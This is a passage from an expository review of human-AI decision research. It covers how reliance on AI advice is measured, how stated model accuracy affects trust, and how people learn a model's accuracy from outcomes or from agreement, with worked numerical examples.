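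The effect of a bonus on participants' effort can also depend on the model's accuracy. Li and Yin paid an extra dollar to anyone who got more than 85 percent right, which meant at least 13 of 15 cases. Assuming the cases were typical, someone who always copied the model would have about a 26 percent chance of earning the bonus with the 76 percent accurate income model, but only about a 4 percent chance with the 62 percent accurate reoffending model. Participants with the weaker model had less reason to think they could earn the bonus, and might have tried less hard for that reason alone. Paying for each right answer avoids this problem, and so does paying for one randomly chosen decision, as *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) did with a $6 bonus. It is unclear whether larger stakes matter much. Kaur and colleagues cite one study in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which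 the amount at stake did not affect trust.

The number of cases per person ranges from ten in Loconte and colleagues' experiment to 50 in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) and 160 in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. Longer runs tire people and give them more chance to learn how good the model is. Short runs contain very few cases where the model is wrong and the person would be right alone. If people get 65 percent right alone and a model with independent errors gets 90 percent right, only 6.5 percent of cases are of this kind, an average of less than one in a run of ten cases and between two and three in a run of forty. An experiment with an accurate model therefore needs many cases or many people to measure how often wrong advice changes a right answer.

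Attention checks remove people who aren't paying attention, but they can bias the result. Loconte and colleagues recruited 493 people and kept 373. Of those they dropped, 66 had failed to place sliders as instructed and 52 could not recall the detector's accuracy. The recall check is risky in an experiment about accuracy because it removes the people on whom the accuracy figure made the least impression. When the researchers put the excluded people back, one of their main effects was no longer significant. The exclusions also left them with fewer than the 454 participants their power calculation required. A safer approach is to test understanding before the main task and let people try again, as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* did in its second experiment.

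Exclusion rules are one reason to preregister a study, which means publishing the plan before collecting data. Loconte and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses, so readers can distinguish those from the checks they added later. The plan for a study of break-even accuracy should also fix the model's accuracy levels, the unaided baseline and the method for estimating the break-even point. Otherwise researchers could try several baselines and report whichever makes a weak model look harmful.

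## Measuring reliance and decision quality

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same decisions, depending on what they count. Suppose two groups judge the same 100 speed-dating profiles with help from the same model. Each group answers before seeing the model's answers and gets 65 right. The model gets 60 right, and its errors are independent of the groups' errors. One group then sees only the model's answers, while the other also sees explanations. People change their answers only when the model disagrees with them.

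| Who is right at first | Profiles | Switches without explanations | Switches with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the model | 21 | 7 | 12 |
| Only the person | 26 | 5 | 15 |
| Neither | 14 | 0 | 0 |

People who see explanations end up agreeing with the model on 80 profiles, compared with 65 for people who don't. But they finish with only 62 right answers, three fewer than before they saw any advice, while the group without explanations finishes with 67. Researchers who treat agreement as trust would still report that explanations increased trust.

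The usual measures come out like this:

| Measure | Formula | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the model's ÷ all cases | 65% | 80% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the model's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 26% | 57% |
| Team accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all cases | 67% | 62% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 60% | 49% |
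| Over-reliance | Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 48% | 73% |
| Under-reliance | Final answers that reject right advice ÷ all right advice | 23% | 15% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong answers corrected ÷ cases where only the model was right | 33% | 57% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right | 81% | 42% |

### How often people follow the model

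The agreement fraction counts many coincidental agreements. In the group without explanations, 53 of the 65 agreements were cases where people had chosen the same answer as the model before seeing it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) note that such cases do not clearly signal reliance, and therefore base their measures of appropriate reliance on disagreements. The switch fraction also excludes these cases, and Zhang and colleagues consider it a stricter measure of trust. But people may switch because they doubt themselves, even if they have little trust in the model. *Why not both?* (2023) therefore sorts switches by both the person's confidence and the model's.

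For answers on a numerical scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If someone puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 40 percent, sees a prediction of 70 percent and moves to 55, the weight is 15/30, or 0.5. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down, which would give 2.) The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. With yes-or-no answers, it can only be 0 or 1, so its average over cases where the person's first answer differs from the model's is the switch fraction.

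Questionnaires measure trust more directly. Papenmeier and colleagues, for example, averaged each participant's answers to 19 questions about trust. But what people report is only loosely related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on the AI more also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so self-reports accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

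Whether an experiment finds an effect can depend on the measure. Rechkemmer and Yin analysed four measures from one experiment. The model's confidence had an effect size of 0.111 on people's belief in its predictions, where 1 would mean that confidence explained all the variation in belief, but 0.000 on self-reported trust. Stated accuracy had a larger effect on self-reported trust (0.035) than on belief (0.016). Both confidence and stated accuracy had effects below 0.01 on agreement and switching.

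### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Researchers define over-reliance and under-reliance by whether the advice was right, but they use different formulas. The table reports over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that matched people's final answers. Raees and Papangelis count only right answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divide by all initial disagreements. Their formula gives 11 percent over-reliance in the group without explanations, compared with 48 percent in the table. Most of the difference comes from the 14 profiles that the person and the model both got wrong from the start, which the table counts as over-reliance even though the advice did not change the person's answer.

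Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in 2023 to deal with this problem. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explain that researchers need to know what people would have answered without advice before they can tell reliance from coincidence. In the notation of the break-even formula, relative AI reliance is s₁, the switch rate when only the model is right, and relative self-reliance is 1 − s₀, where s₀ is the switch rate when only the person is right.

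The two measures need to be read together, because someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100 percent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and someone who never switches gets the reverse. Becoming more cautious about switching, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong, lowers relative AI reliance and raises relative self-reliance. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found this pattern in slower decisions, where people rejected more right advice but also kept more of their own right answers. Overall, relative AI reliance tended to be high and relative self-reliance low, so people often deferred to the AI when it was wrong.

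### When only the model's accuracy changes

In experiments that vary model accuracy, several measures also change even when people's behaviour does not. In the earlier calculation, people ignored the model's advice, but their agreement with it still rose from 53 percent when the model was 60 percent accurate to 62 percent when it was 90 percent accurate.

The switch fraction would correctly be zero for both models, but it can also change with model accuracy when people's responses to right and wrong advice stay the same. Suppose people accept 34 percent of right opposing advice and 20 percent of wrong opposing advice, whichever model they use. Their switch fraction is 26 percent with the weaker model and 32 percent with the stronger one, because more of the stronger model's opposing advice is right. Over-reliance by Raees and Papangelis's formula falls from 11 to 3 percent, because people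 using the stronger model have fewer chances to abandon a right answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance stay at 34 and 80 percent because each counts only the cases where that kind of behaviour was possible. Papenmeier and colleagues made a similar correction. They divided the number of times people changed a right answer to the classifier's wrong one by the number of opportunities to do so, since there are very few with a highly accurate classifier. This makes the comparison fair, but with an accurate model, relative self-reliance is still calculated from very few cases.

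### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Over-reliance is also judged in hindsight. Someone who follows a 90 percent accurate model and turns out to be wrong may still have made the best choice available. The ideal decision-maker in the framework by Guo and colleagues avoids this problem by picking whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the case, the person's own answer and the AI's recommendation.

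Suppose that the 47 disagreements among the 100 profiles come in two types that people could learn to recognise. The model is right on 15 of the 20 profiles of one type, but on only 6 of the 27 profiles of the other. The ideal decision-maker follows the model on the 20 and keeps the person's answer on the 27, which gives 36 right answers. Adding the 39 profiles that both had right at first gives a score of 75, which Guo and colleagues call the rational benchmark. Their rational baseline is the better of the scores from always following the model and never following it, which here is 65.

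The next step is to find the best score possible with the number of switches people actually made. The group without explanations switched 12 times. If all 12 switches had been on the type of profile where the model is usually right, the group could have expected 71 right answers, but it got 67. Of its 8-point shortfall from the benchmark, 4 points came from switching too rarely and 4 from switching on the wrong profiles. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 10 points here.

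| | Switches (ideal: 20) | Best score with that many switches | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 12 | 71 | 67 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| With explanations | 27 | 71 | 62 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With explanations, people went from switching to the model's answer too rarely to switching too often, and the two errors were about equally harmful. Most of the loss came from people becoming worse at choosing when to switch. Telling them to trust the model less would recover at most 4 of the 13 points they lost.

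Guo and colleagues found something similar in real data when they reanalyzed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which tested explanations on law school admission questions. Bansal's team suspected that explanations did not help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team confirmed that people relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

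In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's 2019 experiment on detecting deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on it, which made complementarity almost impossible. In Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues' 2021 experiment on predicting rearrest, asking people to answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

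Distinguishing how much people rely on an AI from how appropriately they rely on it also helps in choosing a remedy. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether practice at finding errors in an AI's advice on hotel reviews would make people more selective in relying on it. People relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If each profile appears only once, an ideal decision-maker fitted to the data learns the right answers and would get 86 of the 100 profiles right instead of 75. This exaggerates how much people could have gained. Guo and colleagues used this upper bound for their main results, then checked their conclusions with a lower bound that groups similar cases.

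### How agreement limits accuracy

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues work out which levels of accuracy are possible at each level of agreement in a two-option task. The range can be wide, as in the earlier loan example. If people accept advice at random, with A as the agreement fraction and a as model accuracy, then:

expected team accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)A

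When an AI is 70 percent accurate, each ten-point increase in how often people agree with it raises their accuracy by four points, even if they can't tell which advice is right. An explanation can therefore improve decisions just by making people follow the AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* may report an example of this. Adding explanations raised its measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

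Low agreement can also rule out complementarity. If the AI's accuracy is a, people can beat it only if they agree with it in more than 2a − 1 of cases, which is 40 percent for a 70 percent accurate AI and 80 percent for a 90 percent accurate one. High agreement makes it easier to beat the AI by luck. If seven of ten recommendations are right, someone who accepts seven at random has an 18 percent chance of doing better than the AI.

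Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a measure of the quality of reliance, Q, which runs from 0 (the worst accuracy possible at a given level of agreement) to 1 (the best). Q is 0.60 for the group without explanations and 0.55 for the group with them. People who ignored the model would score 0.65, because Q also reflects what they already knew.

They describe Q as independent of AI accuracy and recommend it for comparing studies, but its formula implies that Q can depend on accuracy. If people accept advice at random and agree with the model more often than it is right, their Q is 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. That gives 0.4 with a 60 percent accurate model and 0.1 with a 90 percent accurate one. In an experiment that varies model accuracy, Q could therefore fall sharply as accuracy rises, even if people accept advice at random throughout.

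### What recent studies use

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Agreement, switching and under-reliance each appeared in 8 studies, and weight of advice in one. Twenty studies also used subjective measures, such as trust or confidence ratings. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these simpler measures are probably more common in the field than in this sample.

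Raees and Papangelis sort the studies by three views of reliance. Ten studies use the "traditional" view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Ten use the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which also includes the person's first answer but leaves out cases where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at first. A case where the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong is therefore over-reliance under the traditional view but is left out under the appropriateness view.

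The other two studies use the "dominance" view of Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which names every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. Its measure of automation bias is an odds ratio. It divides the odds of a case in which the person gave up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds of a case in which the person kept a right answer despite wrong advice. A value above 1 means the advice has a harmful influence. In the example, the ratio is 0.2 without explanations and 1.4 with them. A matching ratio for right advice, which compares wrong answers kept with wrong answers corrected, falls from 2.2 to 0.7, a sign that explanations also made people more willing to accept help.

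### Which measures can locate the break-even accuracy

Only comparing team accuracy with unaided accuracy shows directly whether a model helps. Researchers can also learn this from accuracy after disagreement if they compare it with the accuracy of people's first answers on the same cases. In the example, 55 percent of those first answers were right, compared with 60 percent of final answers after advice alone and 49 percent after advice with explanations.

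Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can explain the result and help predict the break-even accuracy. With these two measures and an unaided accuracy of 65 percent, the earlier formula gives a break-even accuracy of 52 percent without explanations and 65 percent with them. The model was 60 percent accurate, so it helped the group without explanations and harmed the group with them. Switch rates may change with model accuracy, so an experiment should measure them at several accuracy levels.

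Researchers cannot find the break-even point from agreement, switching, the weight of advice or self-reported trust, because none of these measures depends on whether the final answer is right. They can calculate team accuracy from model accuracy and over-reliance and under-reliance, as defined in the table, but they still need people's unaided accuracy for comparison. Guo and colleagues' rational baseline can serve as that comparison only when the model is less accurate than people, because it then equals their unaided accuracy. When the model is more accurate, the rational baseline equals the model's own accuracy, and people can fall short of that while still gaining from the advice.

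## Telling people how accurate the model is

The agreement and switch fractions can show whether people respond to an accuracy figure at all, although they cannot identify the break-even accuracy. Yin and colleagues used them to test this in three preregistered experiments with speed-dating profiles. In the first, some of the 1,994 workers saw no accuracy figure, and the rest saw a figure of 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent, which was repeated with every prediction.

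Yin and colleagues built four models, which scored 60, 70, 90 and 95 percent on 500 held-out speed daters. They used forty profiles on which all four models gave the same answers, so everyone saw the same predictions and nobody received a false accuracy figure.

Workers judged twenty profiles, saw a screen with their own score and the model's, and then judged the other twenty. The model's score was 16 out of 20 for everyone, and workers never learned the right answer for any individual profile. The first half of the experiment therefore shows the effect of the stated accuracy alone, and the second half shows how much of that effect remains once people know the model's record.

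### Before and after the feedback screen

The effect sizes below give the share of the variation between workers that stated accuracy accounted for:

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All six effects are statistically significant. Stated accuracy accounted for about a fifth as much variation after feedback as before, but this measure uses squared differences, so it exaggerates the change. If workers within each group varied about as much as before, the differences between groups shrank by a little more than half.

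Before feedback, the groups formed two clusters. Workers told that the model was 60 or 70 percent accurate behaved much like those told nothing, and workers told 90 or 95 percent followed the model more. Of the 39 significant differences between pairs of groups, 37 were between the two clusters. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, summarise the averages as about 75 percent agreement in the lower cluster and 80 percent in the upper one. This five-point difference understates how much more the upper cluster followed the model, because much of the agreement existed before anyone saw a prediction. The switch fraction in the lower cluster was about 30 percent, so initial agreement must have been about 64 percent. To reach 80 percent, workers in the upper cluster had to switch in about 44 percent of disagreements.

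No group read an accuracy figure between 70 and 90 percent, so the experiment cannot show where in that range people start to pay attention, or whether the change is sudden. After feedback, the clusters mostly disappeared. No two groups differed significantly in agreement, and only five pairs did in switching. In four of those pairs, one group had read 60 percent and the other 90 or 95.

He and colleagues see under-reliance in the upper cluster, because people agreed with a model described as 95 percent accurate only 80 percent of the time. People who believe that figure and cannot tell good advice from bad do best by agreeing every time, so the shortfall is 20 percentage points rather than 15.

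Yin and colleagues also tested whether money mattered by paying a randomly chosen share of workers 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4, on top of the $1.50 everyone earned. The bonus had no significant effect on agreement, switching or reported trust in either half, and it did not change the effect of stated accuracy on how often people followed the model. So a lack of incentive probably does not explain why workers told the model was 60 percent accurate did not differ from those given no figure. Much higher stakes, such as those in a doctor's decisions, could still produce a different result.

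### When the model does badly or perfectly

The second experiment, with 757 new workers, repeated the design with stated accuracies of 60 and 90 percent. The model got 11 of the first 20 profiles right (55 percent) for some workers and all 20 right for others. Before feedback, a stated accuracy of 90 percent made workers in both versions follow the model more than a stated accuracy of 60 percent did. After feedback, it still did so for workers who had seen the model get all 20 right, but the difference was not significant for those who had seen it get 11 right (p = 0.51 for agreement and 0.52 for switching).

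People may be quicker to give up a stated accuracy that is too high than one that is too low. If they dropped any figure that the evidence contradicted, the difference between workers who had read 60 percent and those who had read 90 should have vanished with the perfect model too. But those who had read 60 percent still followed it less, even though a model that is really 60 percent accurate would get all twenty right only about once in 27,000 attempts. The evidence against the 90 percent figure was about as strong, since a model that is really 90 percent accurate would get 11 or fewer right out of twenty only about once in 17,000 attempts.

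The experiment may also have missed a small effect. Each group had about 190 workers. If the effect that remained after feedback in the first experiment was mainly a difference between the two clusters, an experiment of this size would have roughly a one in three chance of missing it.

The third experiment gives some support to this second possibility. Yin and colleagues told each of 1,042 workers that the model was either 50 or 90 percent accurate, and showed them a model that got 55, 80 or 100 percent of the first twenty profiles right. In the second half, all six groups saw identical predictions, so any difference between them had to come from what they had read or seen earlier. Observed accuracy significantly affected how much workers followed the model, whichever figure they had been told. Stated accuracy also mattered at all three levels of observed accuracy, including 55 percent.

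Yin and colleagues think the effect reappeared because 50 and 90 percent are further apart than 60 and 90. It may also matter that 50 percent is chance level, while 60 percent suggests that the model does better than guessing.

### Comparing the model with oneself

In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after feedback in all ten groups, even among people who had read that the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate and then learned that it had scored only 80 percent. If they had been comparing the two figures, they should have trusted the model less.

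Yin and colleagues considered two other comparisons that people might make. They might compare their own score with the stated figure, or with the model's actual score. To separate these, the researchers looked at workers whose own score was above the stated figure but below the model's 80 percent. Comparing themselves with the stated figure would have led these workers to follow the model less. They followed it more:

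| Stated accuracy and payment | Workers | Change in switch fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, flat pay | 75 | +15 points |
| 60%, with bonus | 71 | +11 points |
| 70%, flat pay | 14 | +23 points |
| 70%, with bonus | 16 | +22 points |

Only the first two changes are significant, since the other groups are tiny. Overall, the pattern fits people comparing their own score with the model's and relying on the model more when it has done better. In the second experiment, however, people who had read that the model was 90 percent accurate and then saw it score 55 percent did not clearly follow it more, even when their own score was lower still. Their disappointment that the model fell short of its stated accuracy may have cancelled out the effect of the favourable comparison.

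This analysis was exploratory and, unlike the main experiments, had no control group, because every worker saw the feedback screen. People might have followed the model more in the second half anyway, perhaps because they were tired or had got used to it. If workers were responding to the comparison, those who beat the model should also have followed it less, but so few workers beat the model that the first experiment could hardly test this.

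### Why following more is not the same as deciding better

Yin and colleagues do not report whether workers' final answers were more accurate than their first ones. Suppose that people get 60 percent right alone, and that a high stated accuracy raises their switch rate from 30 to 44 percent, whether the advice is right or wrong. The higher switch rate increases the gain from advice from 6 points to 8.8 if the model is 80 percent accurate, but increases the loss from 1.5 points to 2.2 if it is 55 percent accurate.

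The assumption of 60 percent is plausible. In the two groups that read a figure of 60 percent, about 400 workers in total, only around four in ten scored higher than that on the first twenty profiles. The version of the model that got 55 percent right was therefore probably close to the break-even point, although it was used on different profiles, which people might have found easier or harder to judge unaided. A reanalysis of the recorded answers could estimate how much the advice helped or hurt.

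### Explaining a figure of 75 percent

People might ignore a moderate accuracy figure because they don't understand what it means. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loans, using twelve facts such as the applicant's income and credit history. Participants answered first and then saw the system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and a second also read that the system was 75 percent accurate. A third read the figure with an analogy that said the system was about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast, as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or as reliable as the French train timetable.

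| What people saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Advice only | 54% |
| Advice and the 75% figure | 55% |
| Advice, the figure and an analogy | 48% |

The stated accuracy made no significant difference to people's reliance on the model, their trust in it or their own accuracy. The study was large enough to reliably detect a moderate effect but not a small one. The result agrees with the speed-dating study, where stating an accuracy of 70 percent worked no better than stating none.

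The analogies did not change reliance significantly either, but people who read them made less accurate decisions. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies made the risk of error more vivid, so people preferred their own judgment to that of a system that performed better. One participant wrote that even weather experts "cannot be 100% sure at all times". This explanation is plausible, but if it fully explained the lower accuracy, agreement or switching should have fallen noticeably, and neither did. Accuracy after disagreement did not differ significantly between groups either. Some of the gap may already have existed in people's first answers, which they gave before seeing the advice on that loan.

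In a follow-up study, 248 people each saw all three analogies. They were much more familiar with weather forecasts than with French trains (5.1 versus 1.7 on a six-point scale), yet they relied on the system equally with both. Because everyone saw analogies, the results can't show whether seeing one lowers accuracy.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why people ignore the figure. Fourteen of the 57 participants who disliked the analogies said the percentage was clear enough without one, and skill with numbers had no significant effect on reliance. He and colleagues think it more likely that people overestimated their own ability. Participants averaged 52 percent on the ten loans, though copying the system every time would have scored 70. In a pilot without advice, 20 people had scored 43 percent on a set of cases that the researchers had chosen to include difficult ones. Someone who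 thinks they are 80 percent accurate has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75 percent of the time. The study did not ask people to estimate their own accuracy, so this explanation is still a guess, but it fits the finding that speed-dating workers followed the model more after seeing both scores.

### Newer AI systems

Other experiments have told people a model's accuracy along with explanations, as Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan did, or confidence scores, as Rechkemmer and Yin did. Some have disclosed accuracies as low as 20 percent. Research on language models has often focused on other kinds of information. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes earlier work in which accuracy information could increase reliance, and then language model studies of explanations and expressions of uncertainty. An overall accuracy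 figure is also harder to define for a chatbot, because its accuracy depends so much on the question.

Recent evidence mostly supports the broader finding that people's experience with a model matters more than what they are told about it beforehand. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. The researchers first told all participants the AI's overall accuracy, but varied the examples and warnings that came with it. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. The set of cases explained much more of the variation in the results than the examples and warnings did.

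This is weaker support than it seems. Participants did not learn the right diagnoses, so they were probably reacting to what was on the screen, such as the AI's reliability score. Also, Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between participants' trust and the AI's performance on the set they were given, which would differ between sets even if everyone trusted the AI equally.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 people judged a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Labels showing the chatbot's confidence or sources had a small effect on people's impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. However, a confidence label applies to a single answer, so it is no longer informative once people know whether that answer is right, while an overall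 accuracy figure is still informative about the next case.

People may keep following an AI that they know has a bad record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned that a language model had argued for a false position in four rounds in a row. It still persuaded them 61 percent of the time when they were unsure of their own answer, and 21 percent of the time when they were very confident. Without feedback, the rates were 89 and 44 percent. Like the speed-dating workers, these participants adjusted to the record they had seen, but many adjusted far too little.

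None of these studies tests the difference between 70 and 90 percent accuracy. Ventura and colleagues did not vary the accuracy figure, and Warren and colleagues varied information about single answers. Decision quality shows no clear pattern either. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming in a face*, a study of face matching, describes revealing an AI's accuracy as having mixed effects on people's performance.

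### Choosing and presenting the figure

Researchers who tell people a model's accuracy should measure it on cases like the ones those people will judge, and should make clear what the figure counts. Yin and colleagues told workers that the model's predictions were correct for a given percentage of people in a dataset, which is hard to misunderstand. People can interpret a percentage alone in more ways. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

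People also need something to compare the figure with. Yin and colleagues recommend asking people to make predictions themselves before they use a model, so they can see how good they are at the task. Experimenters should then show people their own score on these practice cases and the model's score on the same cases. Without their own score, people may go on overestimating themselves, as He and colleagues suspect their participants did.

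The sample size behind a figure also matters. With 500 held-out cases, an accuracy of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. A score of 16 out of 20 is much less informative because it is compatible with a true accuracy from about 58 to 92 percent. Suppose a worker knew that the 90 percent figure came from 500 cases and believed that the new profiles were of the same kind. Pooling the two samples would lower their estimate only to 89.6 percent. If they had read 60 percent instead, pooling would raise their estimate to 60.8 percent.

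By this standard, the speed-dating workers gave twenty profiles far too much weight. But they had read only that the dataset was large, and relying more on recent experience is sensible if the new cases might differ from the old ones. A designer can give the range as well as the accuracy figure, and warn people that a short run of good or bad predictions is weak evidence of the model's accuracy.

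The same accuracy can also be stated as a success rate or an error rate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* compared students classifying tissue samples who read that an AI was 80 percent correct, that it was 20 percent wrong, or neither. As the title indicates, a warning about errors made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. An experiment on stated accuracy should therefore use the same framing at every accuracy level, or it may confuse the effect of the number with that of the wording.

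If a stated figure is wrong, it probably matters whether it is too high or too low. Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought that low confidence in a right answer would be confusing but acceptable, whereas high confidence in a wrong answer would badly damage their trust. They were reacting to imagined situations, but their views fit the speed-dating experiment, in which workers did not warm to a model that fell far short of its stated accuracy of 90 percent.

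People may not notice that a model's stated accuracy is false until they see its record. In the second speed-dating experiment, workers who read that the model was 90 percent accurate followed it more than those who read 60 percent, although it was wrong about almost half of the profiles. In the third experiment, the stated figure still influenced people after they had seen a score that contradicted it. Yin and colleagues kept displaying the original figure with every prediction, which may have prolonged its influence. When a model's accuracy drops in use, its operator should replace the old figure on the screen rather than rely on users to discount it.

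## Letting people learn accuracy from outcomes or from agreement

What people can learn about a model depends on the feedback they get. Some experimenters show the right answer after every case. Others show a summary score after a block of cases. Yin and colleagues did this after the first twenty profiles in their speed-dating experiments, and a stated accuracy figure lost much of its influence once workers had seen the model's score. Many experimenters give no feedback, so people have to judge the model by whether its answers look right to them.

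### How much a run of cases reveals

Even complete feedback is weak evidence of a model's accuracy over a short run. A model that is right 70 percent of the time has about a 24 percent chance of getting at least 16 of 20 cases right, which makes it look at least 80 percent accurate. A model that is right 80 percent of the time has about a 20 percent chance of getting 14 or fewer right. A person would need to see about 200 outcomes to have no more than a 5 percent chance of mistaking either model for the other.

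People who never see outcomes can still notice how often the model agrees with them, but agreement is usually much weaker evidence of accuracy than outcomes are. When a case has two options and the model's errors are independent of the person's, someone who is right half the time agrees with the model half the time, however accurate it is. For someone who is right 65 percent of the time, a ten-point rise in model accuracy raises agreement by only three points, by the earlier agreement formula.

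| What the person sees | Difference between a 70% and an 80% model | Cases needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 10 points | About 200 |
| Agreement, if the person is right 90% of the time | 8 points | About 350 |
| Agreement, if the person is right 65% of the time | 3 points | About 2,900 |
| Agreement, if the person is at chance | None | No number is enough |

It therefore makes sense to pay attention to agreement only on cases where you feel sure of the answer. This works only if you are usually right when you feel sure.

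### Judging a model by agreement

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge models this way. In a pilot study, 315 online workers judged speed-dating profiles and rated their confidence. Lu and Yin then picked 20 profiles on which workers were confident and at least 80 percent gave the same answer. The majority answer was right on 14 of these and wrong on six.

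In the first experiment, 301 new workers judged the 20 profiles with help from one of three models. Lu and Yin set the models' predictions by hand so that all three were right on 14 profiles but matched the majority answer to different degrees:

| Model | Matches the majority answer | Majority errors it gets right | Profiles where the majority or the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | 8 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 20 |
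| Medium agreement | 14 of 20 | 3 of 6 | 17 |
| High agreement | 20 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 14 |

Workers got no feedback. They then judged ten profiles that people in the pilot had felt unsure about, and all three models made identical predictions on these. Workers who had used the high-agreement model followed its advice more than those who had used the low-agreement model, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation in the agreement fraction and half a standard deviation in the switch fraction. Workers with the high-agreement model also thought their model was more accurate, although all three had the same record.

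The model that workers trusted most repeated all six mistakes that most of them were confident about, so it could help them least on the first 20 profiles. The low-agreement model was right on those six profiles, but workers trusted it less because it disagreed with them. People who judge models by agreement will over-rely on models that share their biases and reject models that could correct them. Shared errors can also raise the break-even accuracy, as the earlier formula shows.

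In a second experiment, with 466 workers, Lu and Yin showed workers the model's accuracy on the first 20 profiles after they had finished them. The score was either 50 or 80 percent. Workers who saw the higher score followed the model more, by 0.39 standard deviations in agreement and 0.32 in switching. Once workers had seen a score, how often the model had matched the majority answer no longer had a significant overall effect.

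Among workers who saw the 80 percent score, those whose model had often disagreed with them seemed, if anything, to follow it more, though the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that these workers concluded they were bad at the task. That inference is reasonable. If a model is right on 16 of 20 profiles, a worker who disagrees with it on ten got between six and 14 right, while a worker who disagrees with it on only four got at least 12 right.

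A third experiment, with 402 workers and no feedback, varied how confident people were when they agreed and disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on confident cases made people rely on it less if they had also agreed with it on confident cases, but made no significant difference if most of their agreement was on cases they were unsure about. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore miss a warning sign. This result is less secure than the others because the analysis selected people by their behaviour during the experiment, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so the analysis kept only the 308 workers who had agreed with it on at most eight of 12 profiles.

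### Showing the right answer after each case

*User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) studied a very simple case of learning from outcomes. Its 21 participants did quality control in a simulated drinking-glass factory. A warning light came on if an automatic monitor judged a glass faulty. Participants could not see the glass, so the light was their only evidence when they decided whether to pass it or send it for examination. They then saw its true condition. They handled 30 glasses with each of four monitors, which were 100, 90, 80 and 70 percent accurate, and rated their trust after every glass.

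Failures changed trust more than successes did. On a scale from 0 to 1, one failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32, and three by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by 0.20, and a fifth added almost nothing. Trust in the imperfect monitors settled after 20 to 26 glasses.

Trust in the 70 percent monitor declined over the 30 glasses, while trust in the 80 percent monitor did not. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest that the minimum accuracy a system needs to keep people's trust is between 70 and 80 percent. Such a threshold could arise because failures affect trust more than successes do. A 75 percent accurate monitor has three successes for every failure, so trust would hold steady if each failure lowered it three times as much as each success raised it.

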